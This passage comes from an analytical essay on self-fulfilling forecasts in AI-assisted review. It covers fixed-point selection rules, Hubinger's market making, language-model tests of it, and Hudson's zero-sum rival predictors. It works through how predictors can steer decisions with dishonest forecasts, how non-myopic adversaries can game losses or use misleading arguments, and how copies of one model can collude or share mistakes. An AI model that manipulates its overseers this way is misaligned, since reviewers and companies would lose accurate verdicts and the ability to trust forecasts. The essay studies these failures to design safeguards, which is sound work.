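The example assumes that both kinds of draft have the same response curve, but a better draft would probably raise the whole curve. We can allow for this with the earlier model of trust, in which the reviewer sometimes adopts whichever verdict the forecast favours. The dividing line is then an unaided approval rate of 50%, because a forecast above 50% favours approval and so produces extra approvals. The amplification is even worse than before, since a draft that the reviewer would approve 51% of the time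 unaided ends up at 91.5%, while one they would approve 49% of the time ends up at 10.5%.

Heitzig proposes reporting a range from the unaided rate to the forecast that retraining would reach starting from that rate. For the two kinds of draft, the ranges are 10–55% and 65–90%. Heitzig proves that such a range stays correct even if the reader narrows it down. This holds if the response is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and if the reaction to an announced range always lies between the lowest and highest reactions to the single numbers in it.

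This leaves the model nothing to choose, as Heitzig intends, but does little to protect the reviewer's opinion. If reviewers respond to a range as they would to its midpoint, they approve 27% of the first kind of draft and 80% of the second. Heitzig acknowledges that the starting point can limit which predictions the answer includes. In a worked version of the startup example, the founder's chance of success without a forecast is 40%. Starting there leads down to 10%, so the answer includes neither 80% nor 90%.

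### Taking the nearest fixed point

If the aim is to respect the reviewer's opinion, the obvious rule is to choose the fixed point nearest the reviewer's unaided approval rate. This point is 60% for both kinds of draft, and also for the reviewer who approves 47.6% unaided. In each case, the approval rate would stay within 13 points of the unaided rate, much closer than at 10% or 90%.

Retraining moves the forecast away from 60%, so the developer needs another way to keep it there. They could freeze it at 60%, but then it wouldn't adjust when the reviewer changed. They could also move it in the opposite direction from retraining, lowering it whenever approvals exceed it. If a forecast of 62% produces approvals of 62.4%, lowering the forecast by four times the gap brings it to about 60.3%. This works if the developer knows the approval rate exactly. With 1,000 reviews, the measured rate has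 a standard error of about 1.5 points, and multiplying the gap by four gives the forecast an error of about 6 points every round.

Heitzig considers and rejects reporting a range from the unaided rate to the nearest *attracting* point. For the 55% draft, that point is 90%, but retraining from 55% leads to 10%. The rule switches between the two attracting points at their midpoint, here 50%, although people's behaviour changes at 60%. Announcing the range can also push people towards the other attracting point and so make the range wrong.

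Heitzig's remaining objection is that choosing the nearest fixed point means optimising for an outside goal. A company that wants the reviewer's own opinion has good reason to adopt that goal, but there may be no fixed point near that opinion, and the nearest one may be repelling.

### Choosing by consequences

Bengio and colleagues would leave the choice to software outside the Predictor, and that software must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. They suggest, for example, preferring the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm. Sometimes no single prediction is stable, as Farina and Perdomo also note, and then the software can choose the forecast with the smallest error. For the reviewers who approve 60% of drafts after a forecast below 50% and 40% otherwise, that forecast is 50%, which is still 10 percentage points above the resulting approval rate.

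To compare consequences, the company needs to know what each mistake costs and how many drafts are good. Suppose that a share g of similar drafts is good, sending a bad draft costs 5, and discarding a good one costs 1. If the reviewer can't tell the good drafts from the bad ones, approving a share a of them has an average cost of

5a(1 − g) + (1 − a)g

This is linear in a, so the fixed point with the lowest cost is always at one end, 90% if g is above five sixths and 10% if it is below. But the company hired a reviewer because it didn't know which drafts were good enough to send. If it already knew g and the two costs, it could decide without showing the reviewer a forecast.

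Counting only harm doesn't remove the need for such judgements. If harm can come only from drafts that the company sends, the rule gives a forecast of 10% for every draft on this curve, however good the draft is. Bengio and colleagues treat withholding an answer as the cautious option, and say that cases where withholding is risky need separate analysis. They also regard defining harm as a normative decision that people have to make. The rule is most useful for harms that the company can recognise without the reviewer's opinion, such as a reply that reveals another customer's address.

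Choosing the fixed point with the best prediction score would avoid these questions, but only by ignoring the drafts. Fixed points at 10% and 90% would also tie under the quadratic score.

### Making the forecast less influential

Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a predictor only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. A company might create that situation by changing the display so that reviewers follow the forecast less.

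This works perfectly with the averaging reviewer, because the unaided rate is the only fixed point whenever the reviewer gives the forecast a weight below 1. Lower weights also make a wrong forecast easier to notice.

The reviewer with three fixed points needs a larger change. Suppose the new display keeps only part of the forecast's influence, so that the approval rate moves only part of the way from the unaided rate to the rate on the old curve. The steepest slope on that curve is about 1.245, so keeping 80% of the influence brings every slope below 1 and leaves one fixed point. Its position depends on the unaided rate:

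| Influence kept | Unaided 47.6% | Unaided 55% | Unaided 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (after retraining) | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 80% | 26.5% | 34.0% | 73.5% |
| 50% | 43.8% | 53.4% | 66.3% |
| 25% | 46.5% | 54.6% | 65.4% |

A single fixed point isn't enough, because at 80% the forecast still moves approvals by up to 21 points. Halving the influence brings all three rates within 4 points of the reviewer's own opinion.

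It is less clear which displays would halve it. Stating the uncertainty might, but the evidence from the sitcom viewers was weak, and the fact-checkers still followed an AI that reported low confidence. If stating the uncertainty works, the effect may fade as the company collects more data and the forecasts become more certain.

Showing the forecast only after the reviewer has recorded a verdict should work better, as long as the verdict is final. If reviewers can revise it, the forecast can influence the revision, as it did when MovieLens users re-rated films. But the company can then measure that influence directly by comparing the reviewer's verdicts on the same draft before and after seeing the forecast.

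Coarser forecasts create more self-confirming answers, but they also stop small errors from accumulating. Suppose the screen shows only ten-point bands, and the reviewer responds to each band as they would to its midpoint. A forecast of 40–50% then produces an approval rate of 41.5%, which falls within the band. Eight of the ten bands confirm themselves in this way, all except 20–30% and 30–40%. The drafts with unaided approval rates of 55% and 65% stay in the bands they start in, with approval rates of 54% and 66%. Retraining on exact percentages would have taken them to 10% and 90%.

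This protection is weak near the edge of a band. The reviewer with an unaided rate of 47.6% starts in the 40–50% band and approves 41.5% of drafts. With 1,000 reviews per round, the measured rate has about a one in six chance of falling below 40% in each round. Once it does, the forecast drifts down to 10–20%.

### Showing every fixed point

The company could also tell the reviewer that forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each come true. But the reviewer would then be responding to the list, and the result might not match any number on it. If the list convinced the reviewer to ignore forecasts, approvals would return to 47.6%. Heitzig gives a similar example in which the startup founder is told her chance of success is 10–90%. The ambiguity unsettles her and pulls her chance towards the 40% she would have had without a forecast. It ends up at 41%, which is inside the range but isn't one of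 the three self-confirming values.

Suppose the company adds a forecast of what reviewers will do after reading the list. That forecast has its own response function, and so its own fixed points. If the list makes reviewers ignore forecasts, the response function is flat and the only fixed point is 47.6%. If they trust the added forecast as much as they trusted the original, it has the same three fixed points as before. By the earlier calculation, the list would have to remove about a fifth of the forecast's influence to guarantee a single fixed point, and about half to keep that point close to the reviewer's own opinion.

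Heitzig avoids adding another number by requiring the set of answers to account for every way of reading it. The reported set must contain every probability that could result from the reader settling on a narrower set, and no others. The smallest interval that passes a version of this test runs from the unaided rate to the retrained forecast, which for this reviewer gives 10–48%. A more even-handed range also includes every self-confirming number, which gives 10–90%. Heitzig leaves open which is better. If the reviewer responds to the midpoint, the wider range leaves approvals at the unaided 47.6%, while the narrower one cuts them to about 24%. The wider range protects the reviewer's judgement better because it gives them almost no information.

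## Competing predictors and adversarial arguments

The rules for choosing a fixed point all use a single predictor. Two other proposals add a second AI system. In one, the second system argues with the judge until no further argument changes the expected verdict. In the other, it makes competing forecasts, and each predictor earns points only by being more accurate than its rival.

### Market making

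The arguing system comes from Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), which describes training two models with a human judge. The *predictor* forecasts what the judge will finally think, and the *adversary* writes arguments that upset the forecast. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether to approve a draft, each round has three steps:

1. The predictor states a probability p(t) that the judge will finally say yes.
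2. The adversary writes the argument that it expects to move the forecast furthest, in either direction.
3. The argument joins the transcript, and the predictor forecasts again.

When the forecast stops changing, or the rounds run out, the judge reads all the arguments and gives a final probability, p*. Training then tries to make these losses small:

- Predictor: −p* log p(t) − (1 − p*) log(1 − p(t))
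- Adversary: −|p(t+1) − p(t)|

The predictor's loss is cross-entropy against the judge's final view. The adversary's loss depends on the predictor's next forecast, so the judge has to give an opinion only once, at the end. After training, the developer discards the adversary and keeps the predictor, which should then give the final answer without the arguments as input.

Suppose a draft solves the customer's problem but promises a refund that the company doesn't give. Reviewers approve 60% of such drafts. Pointing out the solution raises approvals to 80%, pointing out the refund lowers them to 30%, and pointing out both gives 40%. If the predictor starts at 60%, the adversary first brings up the refund, because that moves the forecast by 30 points, while the solution would move it by only 20. The adversary then brings up the solution, which raises the forecast from 30% to 40%, and has no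 more arguments to make. A fully trained predictor would predict 40% from the start.

The name comes from an analogy with a trader who can influence the event they are betting on. If a share that pays $1 on approval costs 60 cents, a share that pays $1 on rejection costs 40 cents. A trader who plans to mention the refund can expect a profit of 75 cents for each dollar spent on rejection shares. A price that leaves such traders no profit should match what the judge would think after hearing everything.

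In this version the judge never sees the forecast, but the forecast can still affect the verdict because it determines which argument the adversary makes. If the adversary could make only one argument about this draft, any forecast above 55% would lead it to mention the refund, and approvals would fall to 30%. Any forecast below 55% would lead it to mention the solution, and approvals would rise to 80%, so the forecast would be wrong in both cases. Letting the adversary continue solves this problem because the judge then hears both arguments whatever the forecast was.

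### Why both models have to be short-sighted

Hubinger requires both models to be *myopic*, meaning that each tries to reduce only its loss in the current round. With the refund draft, a myopic adversary moves the forecast by 30 points and then by 10. An adversary that planned ahead would start with the weaker argument, moving the forecast from 60% to 80% and then down to 40%, for a total of 60 points instead of 40.

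It could also release information in tiny pieces. If the predictor can't foresee them, splitting the same information into 100 equal, independent pieces makes the total movement about ten times as large. An older proposal by Katja Grace, which paid a liar for every change of mind, had the same weakness, and Paul Christiano had rejected it for that reason.

Hubinger considers the requirement an advantage because most safety proposals need some kind of short-sightedness, and planning across steps should be easier to detect than planning across whole training episodes. An inspector only has to find out whether a model plans ahead at all, not how far. But the proposed inspector is the predictor itself, which answers questions about both models, and its answers become part of their losses. If the predictor already plans ahead, its answers may be unreliable.

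The predictor also has to ignore the effect of its own forecasts, which a purely predictive loss doesn't guarantee. Hubinger wants it to behave like a counterfactual oracle rather than like Predict-O-Matic.

### Forecasts that survive an argument

Hubinger later revised the procedure to let the adversary ask the predictor any question and quote the answers. The judge can then see forecasts in the arguments, including forecasts of the judge's own opinion. In the comments, Hubinger suggests the argument that, because the predictor expects the judge not to be convinced by a claim on reflection, the judge shouldn't trust it. A deferential judge could easily make that forecast come true.

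A market-making equilibrium, unlike an ordinary fixed point, has to survive every further argument the adversary can find. For the reviewer with self-confirming forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, an argument that lowers approvals by 2.3 points at every forecast removes the two higher ones, and one that raises approvals by 5.5 points removes the two lower ones. So fairly minor criticism of the draft would overturn a forecast of 90%.

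This test can still leave more than one answer. If the reviewer hears both arguments, approvals are 3.2 points higher than before at every forecast, and the self-confirming forecasts are about 17%, 47% and 97%. In the version without quoted forecasts, the same two arguments would give a single answer, 50.8%.

The adversary might resolve this by telling the reviewer that the other forecasts would also have come true. If that made the reviewer ignore forecasts, approvals would return to 50.8%. The adversary would earn 34 points for overturning the 17% forecast and 46 for overturning the 97% one. Market making can therefore reward a model for exposing a self-fulfilling forecast, which ordinary training on verdicts doesn't do. This works only if the reviewer finds the explanation more convincing than the forecast.

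### Convincing answers and correct ones

A verdict that no argument would change may still be wrong. Hubinger accepts that people might find some false arguments more convincing than any true ones. A commenter, Ofer, described an extreme case in which the first argument changes the judge's mind and persuades them not to read the rest.

Hubinger's main defence is cross-examination. The procedure saves a copy of the adversary with each argument, and in later rounds the adversary can question the earlier copy or inspect its internal workings. If it exposes a lie, the judge should change their mind again, which earns the adversary a reward. Over time, this should remove the incentive to lie. Cross-examination could catch statements that the adversary knows are false, but it is less useful against honest mistakes or a misleading selection of true facts.

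Another objection, from the comments on the post, compares market making with *debate*, an earlier proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the judge can check only one addition of two numbers at a time. In a debate, one side states the totals of both halves, the other disputes one of them, and they repeat this on the disputed half. After about ten steps, they reach an addition the judge can check. Under market making, the judge has no reason to trust the adversary's claim about half the list, so they would need about a thousand arguments.

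Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's answers for the two halves of the list, so that the judge only has to add them. If the predictor is right about shorter lists, one argument is enough to correct it on a longer one, so it can learn longer and longer lists. Hubinger thought this might even let market making answer harder questions than debate can.

But the judge must then trust answers they can't check. The critic pointed out that an adversary could defend 8 − 5 = 2 by quoting the predictor's claim that 2 + 5 = 8, and vice versa. Each false answer supports the other, much as a self-fulfilling forecast supports itself. Arithmetic avoids this circularity if every question leads to a smaller one. Whether a reply sounds polite doesn't break down in the same way, so relying on the predictor's other answers may not help with the judgements that developers most need people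 to make.

The process might also never settle. Suppose 60 of 100 coins landed heads, and the judge can see only ten of them. The judge counts the visible heads and assumes that half of the unseen coins are heads. If the ten coins are chosen at random, the judge's estimate averages 51 heads. The adversary would earn nothing if the predictor could foresee the final estimate, so the adversary does better by revealing coins at random. Each coin then moves the forecast by about half a head.

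Hubinger replied that an adversary isn't myopic in the intended sense if it accounts for how its habits shaped the predictor's training. The critic doubted that training would reliably produce that kind of myopia, and they had no experiment to settle the question.

### Tests with language models

Holmes (2024), in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, showed that openly available language models could play both roles, but didn't implement the training. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, ran a much larger test, using prompts instead of training. One copy of a model gave an answer, its reasoning and a probability. A second copy argued for whatever would change that probability most, and the first copy answered again. This repeated until the first copy had given ten answers, or its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of each other.

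Gho and colleagues tried 16 models on five tests of factual knowledge, common sense and ethics, and compared each model's last answer with its first. The Qwen3 family, which had the largest gains, gives the clearest picture of how the effect varies with size:

| Size of Qwen3 model (parameters) | Average gain over five tests | Largest gain on one test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.0 points | 1.2 points |
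| 1.7 billion | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| 4 billion | 10.5 | 19.0 |
| 8 billion | 14.0 | 18.2 |
| 14 billion | 8.3 | 20.1 |
| 32 billion | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| 235 billion | 6.5 | 13.0 |

Gho and colleagues suggest that the smallest models can't make good use of the arguments, while the largest have less room to improve. Results outside this family were weaker. GPT-4.1 gained 0.8 points on average and gpt-oss-20b lost 1.2. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model gained 17 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but lost 1 to 2 points on two of the three ethics tests. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8 points higher than with debate, although debate sometimes improved more on its own starting point.

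These gains are only weak evidence for Hubinger's proposal. There was no human judge, so the predictor was in effect forecasting its own final opinion. The improvement over the first answer also may not be due to the adversary's arguments, because a model that reconsidered its answer several times without them might have improved too.

The stopping rule was also too loose. Answers of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35 would count as an equilibrium, even though the verdict has changed and the probability is still falling. The slow fall from 55% to 10% under repeated retraining would have satisfied the rule at every stage.

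### A forecast for every option

A forecast usually changes events only through what people do in response. In the rival-forecaster proposal, Hudson therefore asks for *conditional* forecasts, one for each action people might take. Once someone has chosen an action, the forecast for that action has no further effect on the outcome.

But a predictor can still influence which action people choose. Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson recounts and that also fits the company's drafts. Suppose draft A would satisfy the customer 50% of the time and draft B 25%. The company sends whichever draft has the better forecast, then scores the predictor on the customer's reaction.

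An honest predictor gets draft A sent and has an average quadratic score of 0.5. A predictor that says 20% for A and 25% for B gets B sent and averages 0.625, because the reaction to B is easier to predict. The logarithmic score in the original example also favors the dishonest forecast, which averages −0.56, compared with −0.69 for the honest one. Nobody discovers that the forecast for A was false, because the company never sends A.

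Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can fix this if there is one predictor, the decision maker always picks the action that looks best, and the rule treats all actions and outcomes alike. A rule that rewarded the predictor directly for satisfied customers would avoid the problem, but the company would first have to put a value on every possible outcome.

In Hudson's hospital example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. Retraining an ordinary predictor never settles on a forecast for these patients, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care and a 20% death rate, while a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care and a 90% death rate.

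A predictor rewarded for its own influence would forecast exactly 70%, the highest forecast that does not lead to extra care and therefore the closest to the resulting 90%. Its average quadratic score would be 0.74, while a forecast just above 70% would save most of these patients but score only 0.18.

A single predictor making conditional forecasts does no better. If it honestly forecasts a 20% risk with extra care and a 90% risk without it, the hospital provides the care and the predictor scores 0.68. If it falsely says extra care would raise the risk above 90%, the hospital withholds the care and the predictor scores 0.82.

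### Scoring the margin over a rival

Hudson's solution is to have two predictors make conditional forecasts and to give each its own score minus the other's. With more than two, each predictor's score is compared with the average of the others. Any action that makes the outcome easier to predict raises both scores equally, so neither predictor gains by steering people towards it.

The company also needs a rule for resolving disagreements. In Hudson's main version, it judges each action by the most favourable forecast that it receives. If both predictors are honest about draft B, there are three cases:

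| Forecasts for A (true rate 50%) | Draft sent | First predictor's margin | Second predictor's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| 20% and 50% | A | −0.18 | +0.18 |
| 20% and 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

If only one predictor misreports A, the decision doesn't change and that predictor loses to its honest rival. If both misreport A, either can gain 0.18 by forecasting it accurately and getting it sent, so joint misreporting isn't an equilibrium. A predictor that exaggerated B by forecasting that it would satisfy 90% of customers would get B sent, but would then lose to an honest rival by about 0.85.

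Hudson proves that if both predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the decision maker picks the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. Among scoring rules that treat all actions and outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this, so honest conditional forecasts are unlikely to emerge by accident.

Forecasts for actions that nobody takes remain less reliable, because there is no outcome to check them against. A company could give predictors a reason to be honest about every action by always choosing one on which they disagree. But even slight noise in the forecasts would then make the choice close to random. Hudson's other rules are less sensitive to small errors.

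Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker had random preferences. Each predictor could learn from its effect on the decision during training, so it had an incentive to steer the decision from the start.

Without competition, the predictor became most accurate about the chosen action, but its accuracy across all actions improved briefly and then fell sharply. The decision maker's results stopped improving at about the same time. When predictors competed under zero-sum scores, accuracy and the decision maker's results both kept rising.

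In a second experiment, Hudson tried to train predictors that had already learned to steer to stop doing so. Competition between two slightly different copies of the same network worked faster and better than removing the reward for steering, a difference that the published version of the paper reports as statistically significant. Competition between identical copies worked about as well as removing the reward. Hudson ran these tests in a small artificial world and calls for tests with real data.

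### When the verdict is the outcome

Hudson's method fits best when the reviewer's verdict is the *action* and the outcome is something else. For example, the screen could show the chance that the customer will be satisfied if the reviewer approves the draft, and the chance if a staff member writes a new reply instead. The customer never sees these forecasts, so they can't affect satisfaction once the reviewer has decided. But much of the human judgement used in AI training has no later outcome to check it against, and in those cases the developer can predict only the verdict.

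The company could instead treat the choice of what to display as the action. The predictors would forecast the approval rate for a blank screen, for a displayed forecast of 10%, and so on, without the reviewer seeing any of these conditional forecasts. For the reviewer with three fixed points, the honest forecasts range from 8.1% approval if the screen shows 0% to 94.6% if it shows 100%. A company that prefers more approvals would therefore show 100%, even though the predictors were honest. A company that wants the reviewer's own opinion would choose the blank screen regardless of the forecasts. It could therefore train a single predictor on verdicts given without a visible forecast and wouldn't need the rival predictor.

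Competition can still help if the company wants to show an ordinary forecast of the verdict. Suppose the screen shows the first predictor's forecast p. The second predictor sees it too and makes a forecast r, which stays hidden from the reviewer. With the quadratic score, the first predictor's margin is

2(r − f(p))² − 2(p − f(p))²

A well-informed rival will forecast the approval rate that p produces, so r = f(p) and the first term disappears. The first predictor then does best by choosing a fixed point, which makes its own error zero. For the averaging reviewer with an unaided rate of 60% and a weight of 0.5, showing 100% produces 80% approvals. The first predictor scores 0.60 and its rival 0.68, so the first predictor now loses 0.08 by exaggerating, where it used to gain 0.08.

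However, all fixed points give a margin of zero, so 10%, 60% and 90% remain equally good for the predictor. Competition removes the reward for exaggeration, but the company still needs one of the earlier rules to determine the verdict.

The incentives also depend on what information the rival has. Suppose the second predictor has no access to the displayed forecast and always predicts the unaided approval rate of 60%. If the reviewer gives the displayed forecast a weight of 0.9, showing 100% produces 96% approvals, and the first predictor wins by 0.26. Zero-sum scoring still rewards the first predictor for moving the reviewer away from its rival's forecast, even though it cancels the benefit of making verdicts more predictable for everyone.

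### Collusion and shared mistakes

Hudson's proofs assume that the predictors have the same information, and the protection against steering weakens when they don't. In the extreme case, the rival has no information and forecasts 50% for everything. Its average quadratic score is then 0.5 whatever happens, so subtracting it leaves the better-informed predictor with the same incentive to steer as it would have without a rival. The most natural way to give both predictors the same information is to use two copies of one model.

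Copies may find it easier to collude, though. The margins always add up to zero, so the two predictors can't both gain from an agreement, but they don't lose anything either. When both forecast 20% for draft A, each gets a margin of zero, as it would if both were honest. The method relies on one of them breaking the agreement to gain 0.18. A copy that expects the other to make the same forecast as itself would expect a margin of zero whatever it forecast, so it would have no reason to break the agreement.

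Hudson's training procedure reduces this risk by holding the other copy's forecast fixed during each update, so the update rewards the model for improving on that forecast. The procedure doesn't control how a capable model will reason about the other copy after training. If such a model had some other reason to prefer draft B, the score wouldn't stop both copies from recommending it.

Shared mistakes are probably the more common problem. If the company trains both predictors on the records of the same lenient team, they may both forecast 70% approval when the true rate is 60%. Their margins will be zero, just as if they were both right. A predictor that corrected the mistake would gain only 0.02 per draft on average, and detecting that advantage would take about 380 drafts under the two-standard-error rule. The company should therefore check each predictor against the verdicts as well as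 against its rival.

Market making has the same weakness if one model plays both predictor and adversary, as in Gho and colleagues' experiments. An adversary that shares the predictor's misconception is unlikely to argue against it, and the forecast may settle quickly because neither copy generates the argument that would have changed it. Using models from different developers might help, but they could still share many misconceptions if they were trained on much of the same text.
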